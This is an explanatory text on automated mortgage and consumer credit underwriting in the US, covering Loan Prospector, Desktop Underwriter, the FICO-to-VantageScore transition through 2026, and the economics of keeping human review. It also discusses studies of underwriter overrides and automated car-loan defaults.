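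This is strong evidence about one task, but Freddie Mac ran the test and was promoting the system that won. All the loans came from one lender, which had already approved them, so the sample excluded applicants its underwriters had rejected. That makes human judgment look worse than it would across all applicants. The reviewers also assessed the loans after the event, and a loan officer who had met the borrowers might have known things that neither the reviews nor the worksheet included.

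### Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter

Freddie Mac put its statistical rules into Loan Prospector (LP), an automated underwriting system it tested with lenders in 1994 and released in February 1995. Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter (DU) at about the same time. In their early years, the two systems applied different kinds of rules.

At first, DU mainly applied Fannie Mae's existing guidelines faster than an underwriter could. LP weighed the risks against each other, much as the worksheet did, so some borrowers whom the old rules would have stopped could now get a loan. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite press reports that LP accepted debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 percent, twice the usual limit, generally for borrowers with offsetting strengths such as large savings. Fannie Mae added similar rules to DU in about 1997.

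For most loans without government insurance, LP returned either "accept" or "caution". An "accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" left the loan with the lender, which could still sell it to Freddie Mac if an underwriter assessed it manually and found that it qualified. The software therefore approved loans by itself but did not refuse any, which left people with the harder cases, where each decision took more work and carried more risk.

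Lenders could write or buy other software, but only Loan Prospector (LP), Freddie Mac's own program, could show that a loan met LP's formula, which Freddie Mac kept secret. For example, a borrower with excellent credit and a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent failed Freddie Mac's published manual guidelines, so a rival program built on those guidelines would normally reject her. LP might accept her. To be sure of selling her loan to Freddie Mac, the lender had to run it through LP. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began agreeing only in the late 1990s to buy loans that some large lenders had assessed with other systems.

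The GSEs did not accept each other's results either. A lender that wanted to compare offers from both had to run the loan through both systems and pay twice. Most lenders that automated therefore chose one system, usually from the GSE that already bought most of their loans, which tied them more closely to it.

Lenders were slow to adopt the systems. An approval from LP cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," a representative of the lender InterFirst told a trade magazine. LP evaluated only 38,248 loans in 1995, according to ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002). In the first half of 1997, lenders still ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system.

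Another refinancing boom began in 1998. In earlier booms lenders had hired many underwriters, but now they could use software instead. Use of the two systems rose sharply and levelled off at just over 60 percent in 2001. The FHA also adopted LP in 1998.

### What the new rules did to lending

The differences between LP and DU allowed Johnson and Tzur-Ilan to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation. They revised their study, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in 2026. It compares nine lenders that started with LP and 17 that started with DU. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the first received new rules. The estimate is a difference in differences:

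effect of the new rules = (change at LP lenders) − (change at DU lenders).

The researchers applied this to about 675,000 home-purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996, comparing borrowers in the same ZIP code, year and income group whose loans went to the same type of buyer. LP raised the share of large loans, those above 2.5 times the borrower's annual income, by about 2 percentage points from an average of 22 percent. Loans also grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's income, or about $2,500 on a typical $100,000 loan to someone earning $50,000.

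The authors checked whether LP lenders were simply more aggressive than the others. They used the main buyer of each lender's loans in 1992, before either system existed, to predict which system the lender would choose, and got similar results. They also looked at loans that LP's new rules could hardly affect, such as those sold to Fannie Mae, and found almost no change. These checks make the new rules the most likely cause, but the size of the effect is less certain. The abstract of the paper's first version, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), put the increase in large loans at around 18 percent.

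House prices also rose more in ZIP codes where the future LP lenders had a larger share of 1993 mortgage lending. Where this share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices had risen by an extra 1.8 percent by 1996. Prices in these places had not been growing faster before. DU lenders had no significant effect on prices when the authors compared them with similar lenders that had not automated, so automation alone does not seem to have been responsible.

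By comparison, the systems saved little time. LP cut the wait between application and closing by 3.6 days and DU cut it by 3.0, although rejected applicants got their answer from LP lenders about 11 days sooner. Lenders bought the systems largely to process loans more cheaply, but those that chose LP also accepted a new view of who could afford a mortgage, based on a formula they could not inspect.

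Economists disagree about how much this mattered nationally. Foote and colleagues agree that lenders relaxed their income limits in the 1990s, but argue that the change mainly helped people with low current incomes and good prospects, especially young graduates, and did not cause the housing boom of the 2000s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found larger loans at all income levels. They calculate that the gradual spread of the systems could account for a 16 percent rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. That estimate assumes that lenders who adopted the new rules later affected prices as much as the nine early LP lenders did, and it is much less certain than the local results.

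Shared software also connected places that had little to do with each other. When Freddie Mac changed LP, every lender using it changed its standards at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in two counties moved more closely together after 1994 if different lenders in each had adopted LP. Lenders using their own judgment are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. In 2023 lenders still used LP or DU to underwrite around two thirds of new US mortgages.

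### Rivalry, law and two dominant buyers

Bhidé argues that regulation did more than competition to make US consumer lenders rely on bought scores and leave their staff no discretion. If competition were the main cause, he reasons, some lenders would have specialised in good borrowers with poor scores. He supports the argument by looking at markets where the rules were different:

| Market | Do fair-lending rules encourage scoring? | Does a dominant buyer set terms? | How lenders decide |
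|---|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | Yes | No | General scores, often alongside the lender's own model |
| US mortgages | Yes | Yes | General scores and the GSEs' systems |
| US small-business loans | No | No | Large banks use their own scores, while some small banks use judgment |
| Consumer loans from large European banks | No | No | The bank's own scores, with some overrides |

The last two rows support only part of Bhidé's argument. Large banks use statistical scoring for small businesses and restrict what local staff can decide, although fair-lending examiners do not push them to. The European banks he interviewed also score borrowers. So scoring spreads even without pressure from US law. Where the law is absent, lenders are more likely to build their own models and to leave some room for judgment.

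Even that difference has other possible causes. Small businesses vary more than consumers do, and Bhidé found that credit databases often got small businesses' revenues badly wrong. European privacy rules let people limit what lenders share with credit bureaus, which makes a general score less useful there. The law probably encouraged US lenders to buy scores and restrict discretion, but these comparisons cannot show how much.

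Cost and competition therefore explain most of the move to scoring in general. Finance companies bought scorecards before the law favoured them, and Countrywide automated because it was short of underwriters. The Minneapolis Fed observed in 1996 that mortgage underwriters were under great competitive pressure to keep costs low and volume high. Competition also helps explain the timing, since many lenders waited until the 1998 boom made automation worth its price.

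In mortgage lending, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) that buy loans from lenders, had the largest influence on the adoption of credit scoring. When Freddie Mac endorsed general credit scores, all three credit bureaus had been selling them for more than three years, but many mortgage lenders still doubted that the scores could predict default. Mortgage lenders adopted scoring widely only after the GSEs built it into the terms on which they bought loans. Even lenders that planned to keep a loan often ran it through the GSEs' automated underwriting systems, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector (LP) or Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU), because the industry treated the GSEs' standards as a benchmark.

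Congress had chartered the GSEs and in 1992 required them to widen access to mortgages. In 1994 Fannie Mae pledged $1 trillion for housing finance and planned to use technology to cut $1,000 from the cost of making each loan. Public policy therefore affected lenders through the GSEs that bought their mortgages, as well as through fair-lending law. The GSEs also competed with each other, if Poon's informants are right about why Fannie Mae followed Freddie Mac so quickly.

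A mortgage lender that preferred its own underwriters in 1998 thus faced cheaper competitors. It also had a disadvantage that cutting costs could not remove, because its underwriters could not issue an "accept".

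## Why the FICO score has been hard to replace in US mortgages

For nearly thirty years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders selling them loans to supply a FICO score for every borrower who had one. A rival score was on sale for the last twenty of those years, lenders complained about FICO's prices, and from 2014 the two companies' regulator was looking for a replacement. Yet the companies did not accept loans with a different score until 2026. Because so many of the parties openly wanted a change, the score is a good test of lock-in to one vendor.

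### Who uses the score

Many companies besides the lender use Ellen Marsh's score of 690. Fannie Mae looks it up in a table to set an upfront fee on her loan, and lower scores generally mean higher fees. If she made a smaller down payment, she would probably need mortgage insurance, and the insurer would use the score to set her premium. Investors use scores to compare the bundles of mortgages they buy, and rating agencies use them to judge how much protection against losses a bundle needs. FICO, as Fair Isaac now calls itself, points to these uses to justify its prices.

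All of them rely on the same old version of the score, Classic FICO. Lenders can judge applicants by other measures, and many large lenders have built their own scorecards. But *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Mortgage Bankers Association* (2024) points out that a lender can avoid FICO's fees only by keeping its loans instead of selling them, which many small lenders can't do.

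If only one GSE changed scores, lenders could sell each loan to whichever GSE used the score that made the borrower look safer. For example, two borrowers who are equally likely to default might score differently, the first 700 with FICO and 720 with a rival, and the second 720 with FICO and 700 with the rival. On either score alone, they average 710. If Fannie Mae used one score and Freddie Mac the other, a lender could sell each loan to the company whose chosen score was 720, and both companies would charge too little for the risk. Partly for this reason, FICO urged the GSEs' regulator to keep the two companies' choices aligned.

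Insurers and rating agencies also need a long record of how borrowers with each score behaved. FICO argues that these firms' rules are based on how Classic FICO performed in the recession that began in 2007, and that anyone using a newer score would have to hold more capital to cover the uncertainty. The argument serves FICO's interests, but a rival can't easily answer it. When the GSEs calculated a newer score for their past loans, they could go back only to April 2013, after the recession, because the credit bureaus' earlier data were not reliable enough.

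### Attempts at change, 2006 to 2026

The three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, launched VantageScore together in 2006. They already supplied the credit reports that mortgage lenders bought, so they had no trouble reaching customers. But a lender that used VantageScore still needed a FICO score to sell the loan to a GSE.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates the GSEs and has controlled them as conservator since 2008. It began work on updating the score in 2014, according to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). RealTrends (2018) reported that FHFA concluded in 2017 that requiring a different score would bring only marginal benefits, because the GSEs' automated underwriting systems already used other information about the borrower. In December 2017 the agency still called an update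 "desirable" and asked the industry how it would affect operations and competition (FHFA, 2017). The Progressive Policy Institute (2017) warned that untested scores could drive away private investors, and that the credit bureaus had a conflict of interest because they owned VantageScore and controlled the data.

In a law of 24 May 2018, Congress required FHFA to set up a process for approving new scores. The law's first effect was a delay. FHFA's chronology, *Credit Scores* (2026), shows that the agency stopped its existing project that July to work on the new process. The resulting rule of August 2019 had four stages. Developers would apply, and the GSEs would then check the applications, test the scores and assess the effects on their business.

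In November 2020 FHFA approved Classic FICO for continued use. In October 2022 it approved two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO's own 10T. Both account for changes in a borrower's debts over time and for rent payments when the data exist. FHFA (2022) planned to make lenders supply both scores with every loan and expected the change to take several years.

FHFA then postponed the change repeatedly. Parts of it were first due to start in early 2024, but lenders and members of Congress raised concerns, according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*. FHFA moved the date to the fourth quarter of 2025, then withdrew it in January 2025, citing industry feedback. Lenders and investors had asked for past data so they could study the new scores. The GSEs published VantageScore data in July 2024 but did not agree terms with FICO for publishing the 10T data until December 2025.

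In July 2025 FHFA changed its approach to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, instead of requiring them to supply two new scores. A week later the GSEs were still not accepting VantageScore. Lenders did not know what minimum scores or fees would apply, or how mortgage insurers and investors would respond, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Are Not Accepting VantageScore 4.0* (2025).

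The GSEs opened the option of using VantageScore to a small group of approved lenders in April 2026 and to all lenders in September. At first, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. From 1 October, the GSEs dropped the deduction and applied one fee table to both VantageScore and FICO, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). On 24 November, FHFA set a tentative timetable for FICO 10T, with a pilot in December 2027 and general use in September 2028. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) reported that the agency plans to retire Classic FICO when general use begins.

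Lenders took up the new option quickly. VantageScore 4.0 accounted for more than 20 percent of the mortgages securitised in October 2026, up from 5 percent in September, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). Bolivar gives a higher figure, over 9 percent, for the trial that ended in September, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The largest lenders moved first. By mid-August, more than 30 percent of the loans that United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket each sent to the GSEs used VantageScore, while other lenders lagged, according to *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026).

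Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of applications in Desktop Underwriter in September included a VantageScore, whether or not the lender relied on it. Some lenders buy both scores. Pennymac, for example, requires both on any loan it buys from another lender that uses VantageScore. Lenders can therefore adopt VantageScore without dropping FICO.

### FICO's prices

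FICO's mortgage royalty hardly changed for decades and then rose steeply:

| Year | FICO's price per score for mortgages |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 |
| 2026 | $10, or $4.95 plus $33 if the loan closes |
| 2027 | $10 for lenders in its Preferred Program; individual terms for other customers |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are what the bureaus paid FICO before adding their own markup. Under the 2026 prices, FICO could license scores directly to the resellers that combine the three bureaus' reports. The $10 fee matched what the bureaus had charged resellers on average in 2025, so a reseller paid about the same as before but FICO received roughly twice as much. The other option costs $4.95 per score plus $33 if the loan closes. On average, it is cheaper than the $10 fee only if the chance of closing is below about 15 percent, so it suits lenders that check many people who never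 take out a loan.

FICO says its contracts with the bureaus had kept the royalty far below the score's value and took years to renegotiate. It also argues that the price is trivial. At $4.95 a score, it put its share at about 0.2 percent of average closing costs of $6,000. At $10, three scores for one borrower come to 0.5 percent of that amount. FICO adds that lenders use its score even for loans they do not sell to the GSEs, and that the GSEs adopted it in 1995 because it was already the standard, although many mortgage lenders still doubted it then.

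Chopra told mortgage lenders they were a "captive customer base". He said that when FICO ended volume discounts in November 2023, costs rose by more than 400 percent for most lenders in one of FICO's price tiers. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, has claimed a rise of 1,800 percent since 2020, which implies a starting price of about 53 cents if he meant a rise to $10. Lenders also pay for scores on applicants who never close a loan, so their cost per completed mortgage is higher than the list price.

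*FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that FICO's revenue from mortgage scores rose 72 percent in the quarter to September 2026, while the number of scores fell by less than a tenth. Revenue per score therefore rose by nearly 90 percent. A seller can raise its price this much only if its customers have no alternative or think the product is still worth buying. For most of the period lenders had no alternative, because the GSEs accepted no other score. The price rises show how much lenders would pay to keep selling to the GSEs. They are little help in estimating what a lender would have to spend to install a different score.

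Lenders have been able to choose between scores since September 2026, which has made prices more informative. TransUnion has promised to keep VantageScore at $0.99 until the end of 2028, about $9 less than FICO. A lender that checks 10,000 borrowers a year with three scores each would save about $270,000 a year by switching entirely to VantageScore. If it stays with FICO, it presumably expects switching to cost more than that, or thinks the FICO score is worth the extra price. Investors expected many lenders to switch, and FICO's shares fell 26.5 percent the day after FHFA announced the single fee table. In November, however, the company said it had seen no significant loss of volume.

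Lenders need months to prepare even for a change in FICO's billing. In November 2026 The Mortgage Collaborative, a network of independent lenders, asked FICO to delay its 2027 prices from 1 January to at least 1 April (Sexton, 2026, *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*). Its members needed to update and test their loan software, pricing tools and fee disclosures. FICO replied that the group had misunderstood the terms and that several resellers would be ready on time.

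### A remediable error or a standard worth its cost

The FICO score predicted default, and nobody in 1995 could have known what FICO would charge thirty years later, so the original choice of the score was not a remediable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

It is harder to say whether the industry should have replaced Classic FICO once better scores existed. FHFA says the newer scores predict default more accurately, but the GSEs' underwriting systems already consider rent and past trends in debt, so mortgage decisions improve by less than the scores do. FICO disputes that VantageScore predicts better than Classic FICO. VantageScore estimates that full adoption would save nearly $1 billion in the first year. US lenders make about $2 trillion of mortgages a year, so that is 0.05 percent of the amount lent, or $120 on Marsh's loan of $240,000. Any part of the saving that comes from lower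 score prices is a transfer from FICO to borrowers and lenders. Neither FHFA's chronology nor the GSEs' guide for lenders estimates the cost of switching, so these figures cannot show that complete replacement was worthwhile.

The case that the GSEs should have accepted a second score sooner is stronger. FHFA's 2022 plan required the whole industry to change together, and it never took effect. Its 2025 plan let each lender change separately. The GSEs avoided a new data format by having lenders put a VantageScore where the FICO score had gone and add a code to identify it. The trial began in May 2026, and about four months later every lender could take part. Some of the work done since 2022, such as publishing past scores, made this possible, but FHFA could probably have offered lenders a choice years earlier.

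Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better product to overcome a rival's head start by promoting it. The bureaus had a strong motive to promote VantageScore and sold it cheaply, but the GSEs' rule for buying mortgages excluded it for twenty years. A government agency controlled both GSEs for most of that time. When the GSEs relaxed the rule and equalised the fees, many lenders moved to VantageScore within weeks, as the path-dependence tests predict for lock-in to one vendor.

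Lenders now have a reason to use VantageScore besides accuracy, so the speed of the move does not prove that it is the better predictor. United Wholesale Mortgage has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and under the single fee table the higher score can make the loan cheaper. A lender allowed to choose the score for each loan can pick the one that gives better terms, so the two imaginary borrowers who averaged 710 can now both count as 720 at the same GSE. If lenders do this often, the GSEs will collect too little for the risk they take, and they may not find out until enough of the loans have defaulted.

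### Another score, the same decision-maker

None of these reforms returns any decision to a person. A lender that chooses VantageScore still runs the application through Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's equivalent. Even for manual underwriting, Fannie Mae has only added VantageScore as an alternative to Classic FICO.

FICO argues that its rival, VantageScore, could reduce human review. Classic FICO gives no score to some people with little credit history, and a lender may then assess them manually. VantageScore scores more people, so some of them could get a disqualifying low score instead of a manual review. FICO has an obvious interest in making this argument, and the GSEs' software can also assess some borrowers who have no score. But the example shows how competition between vendors can extend automation to people the old product left out.

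*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference* proposed a bigger change than a second vendor: an open-source AI model that lenders and investors could share, with public information about its main inputs. That would address FICO's prices and secrecy, but a model would still produce the score. Marsh might score 710 under the new model instead of 690, and Desktop Underwriter's result would still determine whether an underwriter had to read her letter from the hospital.

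## Whether competition forces lenders to drop human review

Competition may push a lender to use a model as good as its rivals' models, and it may also push the lender to stop checking what the model recommends. These pressures are different, because a lender can need a better model without having any reason to dismiss its underwriters. A common explanation for why lenders leave so many decisions to software combines the two, holding that a lender that keeps human reviewers has higher costs and gives slower answers than its rivals, so it must drop the reviewers or lose business.

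### When a rival has the better model

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. They all apply first to a lender with an accurate model, which rejects 80 of those who would default and, by mistake, 100 of the 900 who would repay. The 180 rejected applicants then go to a rival. Of these, 44 percent would default, compared with 10 percent of the original 1,000. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the rival attracts riskier customers than average and cannot easily tell which of them would default.

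The rival's model rejects half of the bad applicants it screens and one in nine of the good ones. The rival earns $1,000 on each good loan and loses $8,000 on each bad one.

| Who applies to the rival | Good loans made | Bad loans made | Share that default | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 800 | 50 | 5.9% | $400,000 |
| Only the 180 rejected elsewhere | 89 | 40 | 31% | −$231,000 |

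The rival now loses money even though its standards have not changed. In practice, some people would apply to the rival first. If half did, it would stay profitable, but the other lender's rejected applicants would cut its profit from $200,000 to about $84,000. Poon's informants described the same problem in 1995, when lenders offered loans to Fannie Mae after Freddie Mac had rejected them.

The rival lender has to screen borrowers better, but it can use human reviewers as well as software. If its underwriters catch bad loans that its model misses, dismissing the underwriters would increase its losses.

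The 100 good applicants who were rejected by mistake are also a business opportunity. Bhidé reasoned that competition should produce lenders that specialise in such people. Suppose a specialist pays underwriters $200 to review each of the 180 files, or $36,000. If they find 60 of the good applicants, the lender earns $60,000 on them, which leaves $24,000 to cover mistakes. Three bad loans would use that up, so to make a profit the lender can accept at most two of the 80 bad applicants. A higher interest rate would leave more room for error. Even so, such specialists may be rare, both because the work is difficult and expensive and because of the regulation that Bhidé blames.

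If adverse selection drives lenders to adopt models, banks in more competitive markets should have adopted scoring sooner. Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, tested this on small-business loans. Bankers had long considered these loans too varied to score, until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment well, especially on loans under $100,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked the 200 largest US banking organisations whether and when they had begun scoring such loans. Of the 95 in the study, nine had started by the end of 1994. Another nine started in 1995, 28 in 1996 and nine in the first half of 1997.

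Larger banks adopted scoring earlier. The researchers estimate that a bank with twice the assets of another waited about 13 percent less time. One explanation consistent with this is that a large bank can spread the price of a model over more loans. In the published version, Akhavein, Frame and White (2005) report that banks with more branches also adopted scoring earlier. The working paper found no link between when banks adopted scoring and how much a few banks dominated the local market.

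That result is only weak evidence against competition as the main cause. Scoring lets a bank lend to businesses it has never met, so a bank with few local competitors could still lose customers to a distant bank. Adopting scoring also did not require a bank to give up human review, because a loan officer could still look at every application.

### When review pays for itself

A lender gains from human review when reviewers change decisions for the better. It pays for their time, and it loses some applicants who will not wait. Review is worth keeping if

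*p* × *g* > *c* + *d*,

where *p* is the share of reviewed files in which the reviewer changes the decision, *g* is the lender's average gain per change, *c* is the cost of reviewing a file, and *d* is the profit lost to delay, averaged over all reviewed files. Some changes make a decision worse, so *g* can be small or even negative for a reviewer who intervenes often.

Suppose an underwriter spends four hours on each file at $40 an hour and changes one decision in ten, with an average gain of $3,000 per changed decision. Suppose also that 2 percent of applicants go elsewhere while they wait, and that each would have brought the lender $2,000. The top row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one or two of these numbers.

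| Situation | Gain from changes | Reviewer's time | Business lost to delay | Net gain per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% × $3,000 = $300 | $160 | 2% × $2,000 = $40 | $100 |
| Rivals answer faster, so 8% of applicants leave | $300 | $160 | 8% × $2,000 = $160 | −$20 |
| The model improves, so reviewers change fewer decisions | 4% × $3,000 = $120 | $160 | $40 | −$80 |
| A crisis makes the improved model unreliable | 20% × $6,000 = $1,200 | $160 | $40 | $1,000 |

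When rivals answer applicants faster, human review becomes unprofitable even though the underwriter's judgment is as good as before. A better model can have the same effect because it leaves the underwriter fewer mistakes to correct. A lender that buys a better model to avoid adverse selection may therefore make review unprofitable without intending to.

Lenders can also choose which files to review. Suppose a lender with 10,000 applications a month refers 500 difficult ones to underwriters, who change 10 percent of the decisions. If they would change only 0.5 percent of the decisions on the other 9,500, reviewing each of those files would cost $200 and bring in $15. Competition would end review of the 9,500 but not of the 500. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector divided the work similarly, so a low share of reviewed loans does not mean that review is about to disappear.

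The last row of the table raises a harder problem. Suppose a crisis comes once in ten years. For every file it reviews each year, a lender with the improved model loses $720 over the nine ordinary years and gains $1,000 in the crisis. Review pays in the long run, but only if the lender can survive nine years against rivals that spend less and its managers still believe a crisis will come. Competition could push lenders to drop review even though keeping it would be profitable.

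The condition also includes only the lender's gains. If the software refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant may lose a house, but the lender loses only the profit on one loan.

### Fast mortgages and small loans

Automation can make mortgage lending faster. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) compared US lenders whose application process runs entirely online with other mortgage lenders between 2010 and 2016. The online lenders processed loans about 10 days faster, a reduction of 20 percent. The automated underwriting systems of the 1990s had saved less than four days. When the number of applications nationwide doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at other lenders and 7.5 days longer at online ones.

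Online lenders did not achieve this by making riskier loans. Their default rates on FHA-insured mortgages were about 25 percent lower than other lenders', after the researchers adjusted for the features of each loan.

Yet the online lenders kept human underwriters. They moved the underwriters into central offices where each could specialise, and used software to collect bank statements and tax returns and to flag missing or inconsistent information. Such software can make review cheaper. In the example where rivals answer faster, cutting the underwriter's time from four hours to two would lower the cost of review from $320 to $240 a file, and review would pay for itself again. Slower lenders also kept most of the market. The online lenders' share grew quickly but reached only 8 percent after six years, up from 2 percent.

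Human review is much rarer in small personal loans. More than 100 banks and credit unions use AI models from Upstart, a US company, mostly for personal loans. In the second quarter of 2026, 91 percent of the loans made through its platform required no human involvement by the company, according to Upstart (2026). For personal loans, this means that no one at the company was involved at any step from when the borrower requested a rate to when the money was paid out.

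Loan size helps explain the difference. Upstart's loans averaged about $6,700 in the third quarter of 2025. If a reviewer changed one decision in 20 and saved $1,000 each time, review would save an average of $50 a file, which would pay for little more than an hour of an underwriter's time.

Upstart (2025) reported that 91 percent of its loans were fully automated in the third quarters of both 2024 and 2025, so the share involving a person did not shrink. The total number of loans more than doubled, and the number involving a person rose with it, from roughly 17,000 to 39,000 a quarter. Some of these people may only have checked documents, without judging whether the borrower would repay.

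Upstart's percentage is also calculated only from completed loans. About four in five rate requests in the third quarter of 2025 did not lead to a loan. The percentage therefore doesn't show whether a person ever reconsiders an applicant like Ellen Marsh after the software turns her down.

### Car lenders before and during the pandemic

US car lenders choose their own underwriting systems, and no loan buyer like Fannie Mae sets a common rule for them. Lenders that publicly sell securities backed by car loans must report whether software or a person underwrote each loan. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) used these reports to study about 4.5 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Software underwrote 84 percent of them.

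Lenders differed widely in how much they automated underwriting. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while Nissan's finance company still underwrote more than half of its loans manually and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. These differences persisted, and the share of automated loans hardly changed over five years.

Competition had therefore not forced all of these lenders to automate, even though speed matters in a market where most buyers borrow through a car dealer, who can send one application to several lenders. Khoei suggests that some lenders keep underwriters because underwriters can consider what a dealer knows, or handle a loan that comes with insurance and a service contract. A car maker might also accept higher costs at its finance company if easier lending helps it sell cars. Five years may be too short for competition to drive out a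 more expensive method.

Khoei also argues that lenders keep underwriters because people adapt better when conditions change suddenly. To test this, the study looks at loans from Nissan and Volkswagen before and after the pandemic began. At Nissan, the chance that software underwrites a loan jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. Volkswagen has similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below one of these scores are nearly the same risk, so a jump in defaults at that point probably comes from automation. In simplified form, the calculation is

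effect of automation = (jump in default rate) / (jump in share of automated loans).

Among loans made before the pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference in default rates between those decided by software and those decided by people. Among loans made after it began, those decided by software were 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years and 14.3 points more likely within three.

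The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Only 2.7 percent of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and software underwrote 34 percent of them. Even if every default had been on an automated loan, the default rate for automated loans would have been 8 percent. The effect could be larger among borrowers for whom the score cutoff decided who reviewed the loan, and the estimate applies only to them. But the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 26 percentage points.

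Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with mixed lenders, which used both software and people. Three-year default rates at the fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the mixed lenders. This is a more plausible size, but the two groups had different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2 percent of loans at the fully automated lenders defaulted within three years, compared with 8.3 percent at the mixed lenders. Khoei adjusted for credit scores and incomes, but government relief payments may still have helped the mixed lenders' customers more.

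Khoei's explanation is that underwriters became more cautious while the software did not change. After the pandemic began, underwriters approved smaller loans relative to the value of the car than the software did. Khoei thinks they realised that relief programmes had inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay off workers. The gap in defaults later narrowed, which would make sense if lenders had retrained their models on new data.

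The reports contain loan terms but not the underwriters' reasons, and the evidence for this explanation has changed between drafts. The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* (2025) reported no significant change in loan terms and found that software had done better than people before the pandemic. The September version found a significant change in loan terms and no significant difference in performance between software and people before the pandemic. The study provides some evidence that human review is worth more in a crisis, but not enough to determine how much more.

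Lenders made little use of whatever advantage human underwriters had. Khoei estimates that lenders with both methods moved only 2.6 percent of their lending from software to people, and attributes this to a shortage of trained underwriters. Fully automated lenders had none. A lender can rebuild its review staff, and one Chinese lender did bring loan officers back, but new underwriters need time to learn the work. In the ten-year cycle example, only a lender that had paid for human review in the ordinary years could gain the $1,000 per file in the crisis.

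### Shared rules and dominant buyers

Where lenders set their own rules, competition is most likely to make them drop human review for small loans and clear cases, especially when a quick answer wins the customer. Review is more likely to survive where mistakes are expensive and a reviewer can learn something the model doesn't consider. A rule that applies to all lenders, or a dominant buyer of their loans, can preserve review where competition would have ended it, or end it where it would have survived.

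If the 180 rejected applicants go to a second lender whose model is equally accurate but makes different mistakes, that lender will reject 64 of the 80 bad applicants and only 11 of the 100 good ones. Of the people both lenders rejected, 85 percent would be bad. But if both lenders use the same model and cutoff, the second will reject the same 180 people, who are still 44 percent bad and include all 100 good applicants. A shared rule therefore leaves more good applicants for a lender with independent human judgment, as long as that lender can afford to keep the loans or find someone to buy them.

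A dominant loan buyer can take away much of a lender's reason to use human judgment about risk. Suppose a lender earns $3,000 by making a mortgage and selling it to Freddie Mac, whose software has already accepted the loan. If an underwriter spots a risk the software missed and refuses the loan, the lender loses $3,000, while most of the savings from avoiding a default go to Freddie Mac. The lender still has reason to check the borrower's documents, because it may have to answer for false information, but it has much less reason to question the software's risk assessment. When the software refers a loan to the lender instead of accepting it, a manual assessment may be the only way to sell the loan, so review can still be profitable.

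The same buyer could also protect review by requiring it of every lender. In the example where rivals answer faster, a lender loses $20 a file by reviewing because 8 percent of applicants leave for a quicker lender. If every lender had to review its files, applicants would have no quicker lender to choose, so delay would cost almost nothing and reviewing would gain the lender about $140 a file. An insurer can also require review, as the FHA did until it began to accept software classifications in 1998. After that, a lender whose underwriters still reviewed every credit application risked losing customers to faster competitors.

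## How often underwriters override automated recommendations

A lender can employ underwriters and still leave nearly every decision to software if the underwriters almost always agree with it. Override rates are the most direct evidence of how often they disagree. Bhutta and colleagues found that US lenders departed from the software's recommendation in about 9 percent of almost 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Some of those departures involved little human judgment, and the figure excludes many applications that lenders decided without a recommendation.

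### Cases missing from the count

An override rate is simple to calculate when a bank has a single cutoff score. Some banks instead set a band of scores around the cutoff and send every application in the band to a person. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, noticed that banks commonly left these applications out of their override counts. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an OCC bulletin to banks and examiners, recommends instead treating the top of the band as the cutoff, so that every approval inside the band counts as a low-side override.

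Suppose that the band runs from 190 to 210, as in the OCC's example, and that 1,000 people apply. Of these, 700 score above the band, 100 in it and 200 below it. The bank's staff refuse 21 of the people above the band and accept 6 of those below it. Inside the band they accept 55 and refuse 45. If the bank ignores the band, it reports 27 overrides among 900 applicants, or 3 percent. The OCC's method also counts the 55 acceptances inside the band as low-side overrides, which makes 82 overrides among 1,000 applicants, or 8.2 percent. The low-side rate rises from 3 percent to 20 percent. The OCC wanted banks to count these cases because they show how well the score works for marginal applicants.

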